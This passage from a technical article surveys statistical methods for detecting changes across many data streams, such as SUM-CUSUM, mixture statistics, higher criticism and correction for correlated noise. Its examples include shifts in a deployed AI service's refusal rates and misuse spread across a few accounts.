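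A fixed threshold of K/α avoids this objection, since each stream must reach it on its own evidence. It limits the expected number of streams named falsely, rather than their share of all streams named. In the experiment with 10 changed streams, it delayed the first report by less than one observation on average compared with e-d-BH, so the stricter standard adds little delay if the team needs only one name to begin an investigation. The delay is longer if the team wants to identify most of the group.

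Neither threshold would have protected the West Sussex doctors. Under the FDR's definition, a stream that really differs from its assumed baseline is a true discovery, even if a nursing home explains the difference. On a misuse monitor, a security researcher who regularly asks about malware would also count as a true discovery. Spiegelhalter and Best therefore recommend using such charts for screening, followed by a cautious investigation in several stages into the reason for each signal.

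## 2010 to 2026: adding up the evidence from many streams

When many streams change together, a global alarm that combines them detects the change much sooner than a CUSUM on one stream. If the secret filter adjustment shifts all 1,000 customers' refusals by 0.1 standard deviations on the same day, one customer's CUSUM takes 605 days to detect it, while a single CUSUM on the average of all customers takes about two days.

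The gain shrinks quickly when only some of the streams change and the team doesn't know which ones. Much of the work since 2010 has been on rules that detect a change in a few streams quickly without being slow when many streams change. All the results in this section assume independent streams, and noise shared between streams can remove much of the gain.

### Averaging the scores

The simplest method, pooling, turns all the streams into one before any testing takes place. Each day, the analyst adds up the K standardised scores and divides by √K, which gives a pooled score z with a standard deviation of 1. If m of the streams shift by d, then z shifts by

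D = d × m/√K.

The analyst runs an ordinary CUSUM on z:

P(t) = max(0, P(t − 1) + D·z − D²/2).

This chart works best if the affected streams all change on the same day and in the same direction. If refusals rose for some customers and fell equally for others, the changes would cancel out. To choose D, the analyst also has to guess the size of the shift and the number of streams it affects.

Since z is a single stream, the earlier formulas apply with D in place of d. For an ARL of 10,000 days, h must satisfy e^h − h − 1 = 10,000 × D²/2, and the delay is (e^−h + h − 1)/(D²/2).

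| Which streams shift by 0.1 | Which streams the team pools | D | D²/2 | h | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | All 1,000 | 3.16 | 5 | 10.8 | 2 days |
| 30 | All 1,000 | 0.095 | 0.0045 | 3.9 | 650 days |
| 30 | The right 30 | 0.548 | 0.15 | 7.3 | 42 days |

(Siegmund's correction for overshoot lowers the threshold the team should actually use, from 10.8 to about 7.1 in the top row. It leaves the delay unchanged, because it adds the same amount to h in both formulas.)

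With all 1,000 streams affected, the pooled shift is so large that the choice of chart hardly matters. A Shewhart chart on z with the same ARL would need about 3.5 days to detect it. With 30 affected streams, the other 970 contribute most of the noise and no signal, so pooling takes slightly longer than monitoring a single stream known to be affected.

Knowing the right 30 cuts the delay from 650 days to 42. The difference is even greater for something like the phishing campaign. If 200 accounts out of 100,000 shift by 0.1, detecting the shift takes about 1,100 days using the average of all the accounts, but about eight days using the average of the right 200. Any outside information that links accounts to each other is therefore very useful, provided it doesn't come from the same scores.

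The 650-day figure also assumes a chart designed for 30 affected streams. A chart designed for a shift in all 1,000 does far worse. Its daily increment is the sum of all the streams' log-likelihood ratios, so each unaffected stream subtracts 0.005 on average and each affected one adds 0.005. With 30 affected streams, the increment averages −4.7, and the chart crosses the threshold only by chance, after about 16 years. In *Sequential multi-sensor change-point detection*, Xie and Siegmund (2013) point out this weakness in an earlier proposal by Tartakovsky and Veeravalli, which adds the log-likelihood ratios before forming the CUSUM.

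### Adding the CUSUMs, or taking the largest

The alternative is to run a CUSUM W on each stream and combine the results. Mei (2010), in *Efficient scalable schemes for monitoring a large number of data streams*, proposed adding them, a rule now known as SUM-CUSUM. It raises a global alarm when

W₁(t) + W₂(t) + … + W_K(t)

reaches a threshold. The largest-CUSUM rule instead raises the alarm when the highest of the K values reaches its own, much lower threshold. This is the same as running separate charts with a common threshold and stopping at the first signal.

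The largest-CUSUM rule and SUM-CUSUM both work when streams change on different days, because the starting point is in effect estimated separately for each stream. Both need an assumed shift d for each stream, but not the number of streams affected. With a second CUSUM on each stream for decreases, they can also detect shifts in opposite directions. SUM-CUSUM suits a change in many streams, while the largest-CUSUM rule suits a change in one or very few because it uses only the largest value.

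In the running example, the CUSUM of a stream that has not shifted has, after a long run, a mean and standard deviation of about 1. The total over 1,000 streams therefore averages about 1,000, with a standard deviation of about 32. By a rough calculation, an ARL of 10,000 days requires a threshold about 90 above this average. When all the streams shift, the total rises by about eight a day and reaches the threshold in roughly 11 days.

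The table compares the rules for different numbers of affected streams. The pooled columns come from the formulas, and the pooled chart has the best D for each row. Most of the figures in the last two columns are rougher estimates. The SUM-CUSUM figures assume that monitoring has already run for a few years.

| Streams that shift by 0.1 | Right group known and pooled | All 1,000 pooled | SUM-CUSUM | Largest CUSUM |
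|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 605 days | 8,200 days | 4,000 days | 1,960 days |
| 10 | 105 days | 2,400 days | 1,000 days | 1,000 days |
| 30 | 42 days | 650 days | 400 days | 800 days |
| 100 | 15 days | 105 days | 120 days | 690 days |
| 1,000 | 2 days | 2 days | 11 days | 530 days |

The main advantage of SUM-CUSUM is that it never performs very badly across the middle of this range. Pooling performs better once around a tenth of the streams change together. The largest-CUSUM rule is best only when a handful of streams change, and it gains very little when a change affects every stream.

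A team can run two of these rules side by side by giving each half of the allowed false-alarm rate, or an ARL of 20,000 days. This adds little delay, because delays grow only with the logarithm of the ARL. A pooled chart's delay for a change in all the streams rises from 2.0 to 2.1 days, and the largest-CUSUM rule's delay for a change in one stream rises from 1,960 to 2,100 days. The pair would still be slow to detect changes in an intermediate number of streams, such as 30.

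SUM-CUSUM is slow to detect shifts at the start of monitoring. Every CUSUM begins at zero, so the total starts about 1,000 below its usual level and takes years to settle there. If all 1,000 streams had shifted on the first day, SUM-CUSUM would have taken about 100 days to detect the shift, compared with two for the pooled chart. The team can avoid most of this delay by running the CUSUMs on stored data before monitoring begins.

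Because SUM-CUSUM needs only one number from each stream, the raw records can stay where they are. *Sequential Change Detection for Multiple Data Streams with Differential Privacy* (2026) presents a version that satisfies differential privacy, a formal limit on how much a published result can reveal about any individual's data. The paper derives guarantees for the ARL and the detection delay, and shows how stronger privacy slows detection. It leaves identifying the changed streams to future work.

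### What Mei proved, and why it helps less with many streams

Mei proved that SUM-CUSUM asymptotically minimises the detection delay for every possible combination of affected streams. As the required ARL γ grows without limit and the number of streams stays fixed, the delay for m streams that shift by d approaches

ln γ / (m·d²/2)

in ratio. This is also the limiting delay for a team that knows in advance which m streams will change. According to the theorem, then, not knowing the right streams costs nothing to leading order.

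In the running example with 30 affected streams, the formula gives 9.2/0.15, or 61 days, but SUM-CUSUM takes about 400. The formula leaves out the noise from the unaffected streams. That noise doesn't depend on γ, so it becomes negligible in the limit, but it greatly lengthens the delay at an ARL of 10,000 days.

Simulated thresholds show roughly how large this effect is. For a shift of one standard deviation and an ARL of 5,000, Xie and Siegmund needed a SUM-CUSUM threshold of 88.5 with 100 streams. Chan (2017), in *Optimal Sequential Detection in Multi-Stream Data*, needed 5,640 with 10,000 streams. By comparison, the natural logarithm of 5,000 is 8.5. Most of each threshold is the total's usual level when nothing has changed, and part of the rest allows for random movement around that level. When a single stream changed, the average detection delay was 53 observations with 100 streams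 and 247 with 10,000.

Wang and Mei (2015), in *Large-Scale Multi-Stream Quickest Change Detection via Shrinkage Post-Change Estimation*, describe the problem for classical methods in general. The detection delay has a leading term in ln γ and a second term that often grows in proportion to the number of streams. With hundreds of streams, the second term can be as large as the first, which they say leaves the optimality result with "little practical meaning". Mei had already posed finding methods with a smaller second term as an open problem in 2010.

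If the sizes of the shifts are unknown as well, part of this cost is unavoidable. Halme and Koivunen (2026), in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, give a lower bound for any rule that has to cope with every possible set of shifts. In the worst case, the delay times the average evidence per observation is at least

ln γ + (K/2)·ln ln γ,

apart from a remainder that stays bounded as γ grows. With 1,000 streams and an ARL of 10,000, the first term is 9.2 and the second is about 1,110. The remainder can be large too, so these numbers don't translate into days, but they show how little the leading term explains at this scale. A rule can only escape the bound by giving up some of the possible changes, for instance by assuming that most streams are unaffected.

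Halme and Koivunen also note that SUM-CUSUM lacks a stronger property, second-order optimality, which requires the gap between a rule's delay and the best possible delay to stay bounded as γ grows. A rule that runs a CUSUM for every possible group of affected streams has this property. But the number of groups grows exponentially with the number of streams, reaching 2^1,000 for 1,000 streams, and *A Mixture-of-Experts Framework for Multi-Stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) cites this growth as a reason to look for other ways of combining the streams.

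When streams are independent and share a common changepoint, the best-fitting group for a given starting day consists of all the streams whose evidence since that day is positive. The analyst can therefore add up the positive amounts and try each starting day in turn. Xie and Siegmund simulated a rule of this form, and it performed poorly when few streams changed. It needed 82 observations to detect a change in one stream among 100, compared with 53 for SUM-CUSUM. The rule's total includes positive evidence that arises by chance, which appears in about 31% of the unaffected streams over a single observation and about 16% over four.

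### The Xie–Siegmund mixture statistic

Xie and Siegmund reduce this noise by assuming that each stream changes with some small probability p₀. For stream k and a possible starting day s, they compute the same quantity as the GLR,

U = (sum of the scores since day s) / √(number of days since then),

which is the average score since that day, measured in standard errors. If U is negative, they replace it with zero. The statistic is

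the sum over all streams of ln(1 − p₀ + p₀·exp(U²/2)),

and the rule raises an alarm when the largest such sum, over all starting days in a recent window, reaches a threshold.

As with the GLR on one stream, exp(U²/2) is a likelihood ratio that uses a shift size estimated from the data, so each stream can shift by a different amount. The mixture with 1 − p₀ discounts weak evidence. If U²/2 is small, the stream probably hasn't changed and contributes almost nothing. If it is large, the stream contributes nearly U²/2 + ln p₀, where ln p₀ is a fixed penalty that reflects the assumption that few streams have changed.

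The next table shows how much one stream contributes at different values of U, with p₀ = 0.1. The last column shows a variant by Chan, which discounts weak evidence differently.

| U | No discount, U²/2 | Xie and Siegmund | Chan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.006 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 2.29 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 8.0 | 5.70 | 1.69 |

In the Xie–Siegmund statistic, one stream at 4 standard errors counts as much as about 90 streams at 1 standard error, compared with 16 without the discount.

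The choice of p₀ is not critical. In Xie and Siegmund's simulations, a value somewhat too high did less harm than one too low. When the affected share could be almost anything, they suggest running two versions with different values of p₀, each with half of the allowed false-alarm rate. With 400 streams, a pair with p₀ = 0.02 and 0.33 detected a shift of 0.7 in two streams after 46 observations on average, compared with 55 for a single version with p₀ = 0.1. When 160 streams shifted by 0.2, the pair took 12 observations on average and the single version took 14.

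Like the GLR, the mixture statistic has no one-line recursion. Liu, Zhang and Mei (2015), in *Scalable SUM-Shrinkage Schemes for Distributed Monitoring Large-Scale Data Streams*, therefore consider it infeasible for large systems that run for a long time. Whether it is feasible depends on how fast the data arrive. Monitoring 1,000 streams with one score a day and a window of 1,000 days takes about a million simple calculations a day, which is trivial. The computation would be a serious obstacle for a system that monitored a million accounts and updated the statistic after every request.

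Xie and Siegmund used a window of 200 observations in their simulations. That would be too short for the running example, because a shift of 0.1 gives an average U of only 1.4 after 200 days.

### Shrinkage before summing

Liu and colleagues keep the simple CUSUM recursion and reduce the noise at the next step. Before adding the CUSUMs, they apply one of three transformations that remove or reduce the small values:

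- Hard thresholding keeps a CUSUM if it is at least b and replaces it with zero otherwise.
- Soft thresholding subtracts b from each CUSUM and replaces negative results with zero.
- Order thresholding keeps only the r largest CUSUMs.

In the running example, the CUSUM of an unaffected stream is above 3 about 5% of the time, so with b = 3, about 50 of the 1,000 unaffected streams contribute to the sum on a typical day, instead of nearly all of them. Order thresholding includes both earlier rules as special cases, because r = 1 gives the largest-CUSUM rule and r = K gives SUM-CUSUM.

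Hard and soft thresholding also reduce communication, which was part of the motivation. A remote sensor, or a hospital that reports to a national disease-surveillance centre, needs to send its CUSUM only when it exceeds b. But the analyst must choose b or r, and the best choice depends on how many streams will change. If many streams change but no single CUSUM rises far, a high cut-off discards the evidence. For example, if all 1,000 streams shift by 0.1, the typical CUSUM has risen by less than 0.1 when SUM-CUSUM raises its alarm.

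Wang and Mei apply shrinkage to the estimated shifts instead. Their method assumes that each stream either stays the same or shifts by more than a stated minimum. If a stream's estimated shift is below that minimum, they set it to zero, so the stream adds nothing to the total. The assumption is reasonable if a small shift in a single stream is harmless, but it would be wrong for the filter adjustment, where the shift is small in every stream and matters because it affects all of them.

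For dense changes, Halme and Koivunen describe a gentler kind of shrinkage, the James–Stein estimator, which pulls all the estimated shifts part of the way towards zero. They compared six methods on 100 streams, keeping the total evidence per observation the same whether it came from one stream or many. The methods of Xie and Siegmund and of Chan were among the fastest for very sparse changes, and the James–Stein version improved relative to them as the change became denser. Standard likelihood-ratio methods performed about the same throughout and could be improved on for both very sparse and very dense changes. Halme and Koivunen suggest running a sparse and a dense version in parallel, but note that there is still no theory for such combinations.

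### Chan's three domains

Chan worked out how fast any method could detect a change without knowing which streams will change. The result covers normal scores with a common shift, in the limit as the number of streams N grows. The fastest possible detection depends on how the number of changed streams, m, compares with ln γ and with √(N·ln γ).

If m is well above √(N·ln γ), the detection delay can approach one observation. If m lies between ln γ and √(N·ln γ), the best delay grows in proportion to ln N. If m is below ln γ, the best delay is roughly (2/d²)·(ln γ)/m, as in Lorden's classical theory, and the transition at ln γ is sharp.

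With 1,000 streams and an ARL of 10,000, ln γ is 9.2 and √(N·ln γ) is about 96, so a change in 30 streams falls in the middle domain. In the denser part of that domain, which just includes this case, Chan's limit simplifies to

delay ≈ (2/d²)·ln(√(N·ln γ)/m).

For 30 streams and a shift of 0.1 this gives 200 × ln(96/30), or about 230 days. SUM-CUSUM takes about 400 days and the pooled chart 650, so the best methods for sparse changes might save several months, but they would still take far longer than the 42 days possible if we knew in advance which 30 streams would shift.

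That figure is only a guide. Chan's limit keeps the size of the shift fixed while the number of streams grows, and at a shift of 0.1 even 1,000 streams are far too few for the limit to be a good approximation. Under the theory, a change in more than 96 streams falls in or near the domain of immediate detection, but the pooled chart takes 105 days to detect a change in 100 streams.

Chan also found rules that achieve these limits in all three domains. The main one has the same form as the Xie–Siegmund rule but gives each stream the score

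ln[1 + p₀·(λ·exp(U²/4) − 1)], with λ = 2(√2 − 1) ≈ 0.83.

Chan's score has U²/4 in the exponent where Xie and Siegmund's has U²/2. Chan derived this from the smallest excess of high values that can be distinguished from chance. Among N unaffected streams, the number that exceed a high level U averages roughly N·exp(−U²/2) and varies by about the square root of that average, which is proportional to exp(−U²/4). The score is the likelihood ratio for a group of changed streams that is barely detectable at every level, so the rule does not need tuning to a particular number or size of changes. The recommended p₀ is proportional to √(ln γ/N), which is about 0.1 for the running example.

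This table gives average delays from simulations by Xie and Siegmund and by Chan, with 100 streams, a shift of one standard deviation and an ARL of about 5,000.

| Rule | 1 changed | 3 changed | 10 changed | 30 changed | 100 changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest single stream | 25.5 | 18.1 | 12.6 | 9.6 | 7.2 |
| SUM-CUSUM | 53.2 | 23.0 | 9.6 | 4.9 | 3.0 |
| Xie and Siegmund, p₀ = 0.1 | 31.6 | 14.2 | 6.7 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
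| Chan, p₀ = 0.1 | 26.8 | 13.4 | 6.4 | 2.8 | 1.1 |
| Chan's transformed CUSUMs, p₀ = 0.1 | 26.4 | 14.6 | 7.7 | 4.5 | 2.3 |

Chan's main rule is the fastest or nearly the fastest in every column. Its advantage over SUM-CUSUM is larger with 10,000 streams. When 10 of those streams changed, Chan's rule took 13 observations to detect the change, while SUM-CUSUM took 47.

The last row shows a compromise that keeps the one-line recursion. Chan applies a similar transformation to each stream's CUSUM and adds up the results. This version detects changes faster than SUM-CUSUM in every column, with little extra computation. However, it is optimal only if the analyst designs the CUSUMs for a shift between one and two times the true size. This is because, in a sparse change, most of the evidence comes from the few affected streams whose scores happen to be highest, and those scores resemble the scores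 a larger shift would produce.

The recursive versions also have an advantage when streams change on different dates. Chan simulated 100 streams in which one more stream changed with every observation. With shifts of 0.5, SUM-CUSUM raised an alarm after 20.7 observations on average, and Chan's main rule with p₀ = 0.1 after 23.0. With shifts of 1, Chan's rule was faster, averaging 10.9 observations to SUM-CUSUM's 11.9. These differences are small, so a gradual rollout is not by itself a strong reason to choose SUM-CUSUM.

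### Higher criticism

The methods described so far add up a measure of evidence from each stream. Higher criticism instead counts how many streams look unusual and compares the count with what chance would produce. Statisticians had used it for years to find sparse signals in fixed data sets. Gong, Kipnis and Xie adapted it to monitoring in *Higher-Criticism for Sparse Multi-Stream Change-Point Detection* (2024).

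Each day, the analyst converts every stream's CUSUM, or another single-stream statistic, into a p-value, as in Gandy and Lau's method. The analyst then sorts the N p-values from smallest to largest, as π₁ ≤ π₂ ≤ … ≤ π_N, and computes

HC = max over n of √N·(n/N − π_n) / √((n/N)(1 − n/N)),

where n runs from 1 up to a fixed share of the streams, such as 20%. An alarm follows when HC exceeds a threshold.

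Suppose that 20 of 1,000 streams have p-values of 0.005 or less. Chance would produce about five. For n = 20, the numerator is 31.6 × (0.02 − 0.005), or 0.474, and the denominator is √(0.02 × 0.98), or 0.14, which gives 3.4. The analyst repeats this for every n and takes the largest result. The analyst doesn't have to assume how many streams changed, because the maximum picks out the p-value level where the excess stands out most. The streams can have different distributions, as long as each p-value is accurate.

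The analyst can also use this calculation to choose which streams to examine. After an alarm, they take the n that gave the maximum and list all streams with p-values up to π_n. If the maximum in the example falls at n = 20, the list has 20 streams, about five of which would be expected by chance. The list is a sensible starting point for an investigation, but it lacks the kind of error guarantee that e-d-BH provides.

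Gong and colleagues also determined how soon detection is possible for sparse changes. If a fraction N^−β of the streams change, with β between ½ and 1, and each shifts by d, then in the limit the shortest possible delay t, before rounding up to a whole number of observations, satisfies

t·d²/2 = ρ·ln N,

where ρ is β − ½ for β up to ¾ and (1 − √(1 − β))² above that. For tests based on the streams' CUSUM or likelihood-ratio statistics, no rule can usefully distinguish a change from a false alarm before then, and higher criticism can do so from that point on. The limit agrees with Chan's for an ARL that grows slowly with N.

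With 10,000 streams of which 10 change, β is ¾ and ρ is ¼. The change becomes detectable once each changed stream's average lies √(2 × ¼ × ln 10,000), or 2.1, standard errors above its baseline. The changed streams still can't be identified individually at that point, because about 160 of the unaffected streams would be at least as high. For a shift of one standard deviation, detection therefore needs at least five observations per stream. In the simulations, with an ARL of 5,000, higher criticism took about 12.

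One reason for the gap is that the theorem controls false alarms only over a monitoring period that is short compared with ln N. Even for a million streams, ln N is only about 14, so the theorem does not cover an ARL of 10,000 days. Teams that need an ARL that long have to find the threshold by simulation, as Gong and colleagues did.

In their simulations with 100 streams and a shift of one standard deviation, higher criticism detected very sparse changes faster than Chan's rule. It took 16.3 observations when one stream changed and 10.3 when three did, while Chan's rule took 25.7 and 13.3. Chan's rule was faster when 30 or more streams changed. A rule that used only the smallest p-value took 18.2 observations for one changed stream, so much of higher criticism's advantage in that case must come from the single-stream statistics rather than from how it combines them.

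The simulations also don't seem to match the formula. With 100 streams and n limited to 20, HC as defined above cannot exceed 5, even if all 20 p-values are zero, yet the reported threshold is 9.93. A single extreme stream can raise this version of HC to at most about 1. The simulations presumably used the older version of higher criticism, which has π_n(1 − π_n) under the square root instead of (n/N)(1 − n/N). In the example above, the older version gives 6.7 instead of 3.4, and a single tiny p-value can make it very large. It is therefore better for catching a change in one or two streams, but it requires care with the smallest p-values, because any error in them has a large effect.

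### A comparison with 50 streams

Most of these comparisons come from researchers testing their own methods. Dandapanthula and Ramdas had less reason to favour any particular global alarm, because their main subject was identifying which streams had changed. They set every method's threshold for an ARL of 1,000, checked the thresholds on fresh data, and then shifted 5 or 25 of 50 independent streams by 0.4 at time 101. The delays below are averages over the runs with no alarm before the shift.

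| Method | Shift used in the calculation | Delay, 5 changed | Delay, 25 changed | Alarms before the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest CUSUM | True shift, 0.4 | 44.0 | 27.5 | 3.6% |
| SUM-CUSUM | True shift, 0.4 | 37.2 | 8.0 | 3.3% |
| Xie and Siegmund | Estimated from the data | 33.9 | 9.1 | 9.2% |
| Chan's transformed CUSUMs | Fixed at 1 | 43.7 | 8.8 | 9.2% |

When half the streams are affected, every rule that adds up the evidence detects the shift more than three times as fast as the largest CUSUM. When five streams are affected, SUM-CUSUM and the largest CUSUM are much closer in speed, and the Xie–Siegmund rule is the fastest.

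SUM-CUSUM and the largest CUSUM had the advantage of using the true shift, which a real team would not know. The Xie–Siegmund rule did not use that information, but it was still faster than SUM-CUSUM for the sparse change and only about one observation slower for the dense one. Its threshold was slightly looser, with an ARL on fresh data of 955 compared with 992 for SUM-CUSUM. This may explain part of its lead for the sparse change, but the difference is too small to explain all of it.

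Chan's transformed CUSUMs did worse because their fixed design shift was 2.5 times the true shift, outside the range in which Chan proved them optimal. When Dandapanthula and Ramdas raised the true shift to 0.75, the design shift was only 1.3 times the true one. With five changed streams, Chan's method and Xie and Siegmund's then both took 11.1 observations, while SUM-CUSUM took 13.3.

The rates of early false alarms differ even though the ARLs are nearly the same. At an ARL of 1,000 and a constant risk, about 10% of runs would have a false alarm in the first 100 observations. The two rules in the top rows have fewer because their CUSUMs start at zero and, with a design shift of only 0.4, rise slowly to their usual level. Slightly more frequent false alarms later offset this, so a team that monitors for years gains nothing from the lower early rate.

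Dandapanthula and Ramdas did not include a pooled chart. By the single-stream formulas, a CUSUM on the average of all 50 streams would take about 6 observations to detect the change in 25 streams and about 71 to detect the change in 5, if the analyst had designed it for the right number each time. Pooling would have been the fastest method with 25 changed streams and the slowest with 5. A pooled chart is hard to improve on for detecting an unannounced update that affects every customer. The Xie–Siegmund rule is a better choice for a campaign hidden in a few accounts, though at a shift as small as 0.1 even that rule would probably need many months.

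## Correlated streams: how shared noise limits what pooling can do

Most results on combining streams assume that the streams are independent, so their fluctuations partly cancel in the average. Fluctuations that all the streams share don't cancel, however many streams there are.

Streams from a deployed AI system share many influences besides news stories. On a public holiday, office workers stay away and the remaining traffic looks different. A new release of a client program that many customers use to reach the model may word requests differently and move all those customers' scores together. If one classifier scores every account, its quirks affect every stream, and updating it can permanently raise all the averages even when users and the model behave as before.

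### The effective number of streams

Suppose that each of N streams has a variance of 1 and that every pair has the same correlation r on the same day. The variance of their sum consists of N variances of 1 and N(N − 1) covariances of r. Dividing by N² gives the variance of the average, (1 + (N − 1)r)/N. Since the average of n independent streams has a variance of 1/n, the correlated streams are worth only

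N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

independent ones. This is the effective number of streams. It can never exceed 1/r, because with very many streams only the shared noise remains in the average.

In the running example, a shift of 0.1 in all 1,000 streams moves the standardised average by 0.1 times the square root of the effective number of streams. The single-stream formulas then give the detection delay for a CUSUM run on this average and set to one false alarm per 10,000 days.

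| Correlation r | Effective number of streams | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 2 days |
| 0.001 | 500 | 4 days |
| 0.01 | 91 | 16 days |
| 0.1 | 10 | 105 days |
| 0.5 | 2 | 370 days |

Adding streams barely shortens the delay once the shared noise dominates. With r = 0.01, going from 1,000 streams to a million shortens the delay from 16 days to 15. With r = 0.1, the same increase shortens it by less than a day.

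These delays assume that the shared noise is independent from day to day. If a news story affects traffic for several days, the shared noise is also correlated over time, and detection takes longer. For r = 0.01 and a shared component with a day-to-day correlation of 0.5, the delay rises from 16 days to about 40.

Correlation also makes it harder to date the change. With 1,000 independent streams, the estimated date is usually exact. With r = 0.01, the average error is roughly three days, and with r = 0.1 it is about a month.

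### False alarms from a small correlation

A team that overlooks the correlation will also get far more false alarms than it planned for. The effect is easiest to calculate for a one-day rule, which raises an alarm whenever today's average over all the streams is too high. For 1,000 independent streams, the average has a standard deviation of 0.032, and a threshold of 0.118 gives one false alarm in 10,000 days. With r = 0.01, the standard deviation is 0.105, so the same threshold is only 1.12 standard deviations above the baseline and the rule gives a false alarm about every 8 days. Even a correlation of 0.001 gives one about every 230 days.

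SUM-CUSUM, which adds up the streams' separate CUSUMs, has the same weakness. By a rough calculation, r = 0.01 raises the standard deviation of its total from about 32 to about 84. The threshold for independent streams, about 90 above the usual total, is then within ordinary variation.

A correlation of 0.01 between streams is too small to detect by looking at pairs, because with 400 days of data each pair's correlation has a standard error of 0.05. The same correlation makes the variance of the daily average 11 times as large as it would be if the streams were independent. That increase is easy to detect, since 400 days are enough to measure the variance to within about 7%. The team should therefore measure the standard deviation of the average directly instead of calculating it from the number of streams.

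With the measured value, the one-day threshold rises to 0.39 and the false-alarm rate returns to its target, provided that the shared noise is normally distributed. Noise from major news events probably isn't, and a year of data may not include a very large event. The corrected one-day rule would also take about a year to detect a shift of 0.1, compared with 16 days for the CUSUM.

### Why a shift in every stream looks like shared noise

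Correcting the threshold restores the false-alarm rate but not the lost detection speed. Each score is the sum of a shared component and the stream's own noise. If every stream shifts by 0.1, the scores on any one day look the same as if the shared component had been 0.1 higher. Averaging a million streams would therefore give an almost perfect estimate of the shift plus the shared noise, but would not show how much of that sum was the shift.

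Only persistence can distinguish the shift from ordinary shared noise, which comes and goes. Detecting the shift is then the same problem as detecting a change in a single stream that consists of the shared noise. With r = 0.01, the shared noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, so the filter adjustment looks like a lasting rise of one standard deviation. With r = 0.1, it looks like a rise of about a third of a standard deviation.

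If the scores are normal, independent from day to day and equally correlated across streams, the likelihood ratio for an equal shift in every stream depends only on the daily average. Moustakides's theorem then implies that no rule with the same ARL has a shorter worst-case delay than a CUSUM on that average, so a more sophisticated statistic would not help. To do better, the team needs data that the shared noise affects but the change does not, or data that the change affects but the shared noise does not.

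### Comparison streams, probes and staged rollouts

Comparison streams are streams that the suspected change cannot have reached but that respond to the same outside influences. They might be customers whose contracts keep them on an older version of the model. Subtracting their average from the average of the other streams cancels the shared noise. With N₁ possibly affected streams and N₀ comparison streams, the difference has a variance of

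(1 − r) × (1/N₁ + 1/N₀).

The table shows how quickly a CUSUM on this difference detects a shift of 0.1 when r = 0.1.

| Affected streams | Comparison streams | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | None (plain average) | 105 days |
| 990 | 10 | 97 days |
| 900 | 100 | 15 days |
| 500 | 500 | 6 days |

Ten comparison streams barely help because their own noise dominates the difference. Whether 100 help depends on r. With r = 0.01, they give a delay of 16 days, no better than the plain average of 1,000 affected streams.

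The two groups must also respond to the shared noise in the same way. If the comparison customers respond 20% less strongly, part of the noise remains in the difference, and the 6 days in the last row become about 12. If the change has also reached the comparison customers unnoticed, the difference will not show it.

Probe prompts remove much of the shared noise, because news, holidays and customers' software cannot affect fixed questions. A change in the classifier that grades the answers can still move the scores. To check for this, the team can have the classifier regrade a stored set of old answers. If the grades move, the classifier has changed. Probes cannot replace customer traffic in a search for misuse, because the misuse exists only in that traffic.

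A provider that controls its own releases can create comparison streams with a staged rollout. Suppose it chooses 500 of the 1,000 customers at random, gives them the new filter, and waits a week before giving it to the rest. With r = 0.1, the difference between the groups over that week has a standard error of 0.023, so a shift of 0.1 is more than four standard errors. If all the customers received the filter on the same day, the standard error of their average over the week would be 0.12, which is larger than the shift.

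The random choice matters because a provider that starts with the customers in one country could mistake a holiday there for an effect of the filter. The comparison works only until the second group receives the filter, because the difference between the groups then returns to zero. An outside auditor usually cannot arrange such a comparison, and may not know which customers have received a release.

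### Removing common factors

Without a comparison group, the team can try to estimate the shared noise from the streams themselves and subtract it. The simplest version subtracts the average over all streams each day from that day's scores. If a share p of the streams shifts up by 0.1, the average rises by 0.1p, and the subtraction removes that amount from every stream.

| Share of streams that shift by 0.1 | Remaining shift in changed streams | Apparent shift in unchanged streams |
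|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.097 | −0.003 |
| 50% | 0.05 | −0.05 |
| 90% | 0.01 | −0.09 |
| 100% | 0 | none left |

The subtraction works very well when only a few streams change. Suppose r = 0.1 and the team knows which 30 accounts to watch. A CUSUM on the average of those accounts takes about 130 days to detect a shift of 0.1. If the team first subtracts the average of the other 970 accounts, the CUSUM takes about 40 days, slightly less than the 42 days for independent streams. Shared noise is much less of an obstacle to detecting a small campaign than to detecting a change that affects everyone, because in a small campaign the other accounts serve as a comparison.

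If every stream changes, subtracting the average across streams removes the whole signal. If 90% of the streams rise, the subtraction also makes the unchanged 10% appear to have fallen. Subtracting the median instead doesn't help here. The median resists a few extreme scores, but when a shift is small compared with the noise, it moves almost as much as the average.

More elaborate methods, such as factor models, allow the streams to respond differently to the shared noise. A factor model treats each stream's score as a weighted sum of a few common factors plus noise of its own. Unequal weights can make a shared shift easier to detect. Suppose 500 streams have a weight of 0.2 on a single factor and the other 500 have a weight of 0.4. Subtracting the second group's average from twice the first group's average cancels the factor but preserves a uniform shift of 0.1. A CUSUM on this combination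 detects the shift in about 14 days, compared with 97 for the average of all the streams.

The combination can't detect a change that follows the same pattern as the noise. A new safety filter might well affect customers in proportion to how often their users raise sensitive subjects, and the customers whose users raise them most are also the ones the news affects most. If the second group shifts by 0.2 and the first by 0.1, the combination doesn't move.

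Barigozzi, Cho and Fryzlewicz (2016), in *Simultaneous multiple change-point and factor analysis for high-dimensional time series*, therefore estimated the common factors, split every series into its common part and its own remainder, and searched both parts for changes. They studied changes in variability and correlation rather than in averages. In their simulations, splitting the data first made it easier to find a change that occurred in only one part.

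In the same simulations, large changes in the remainders also appeared as changes in the common part. Barigozzi and colleagues consider this "spillover" effect natural, because a prominent change itself acts as a common factor. A monitoring team that discards the common part as noise could therefore discard the change it is looking for. If the team keeps the common part, it can detect a uniform shift, but no faster than with a CUSUM on the average.

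### Searching correlated records

*Change-point detection in panel data via double CUSUM statistic* (Cho, 2016) develops a test for stored records that tolerates correlation both over time and across streams. For each possible date, the test computes every stream's retrospective CUSUM statistic and sorts the absolute values from largest to smallest. It then compares the average of the m largest with the level of the rest, for every possible m, and selects the date and m with the strongest contrast. The threshold comes from a bootstrap that imitates both kinds of correlation. In Cho's simulations, thresholds that other researchers had proposed for independent streams were too sensitive to correlation across streams.

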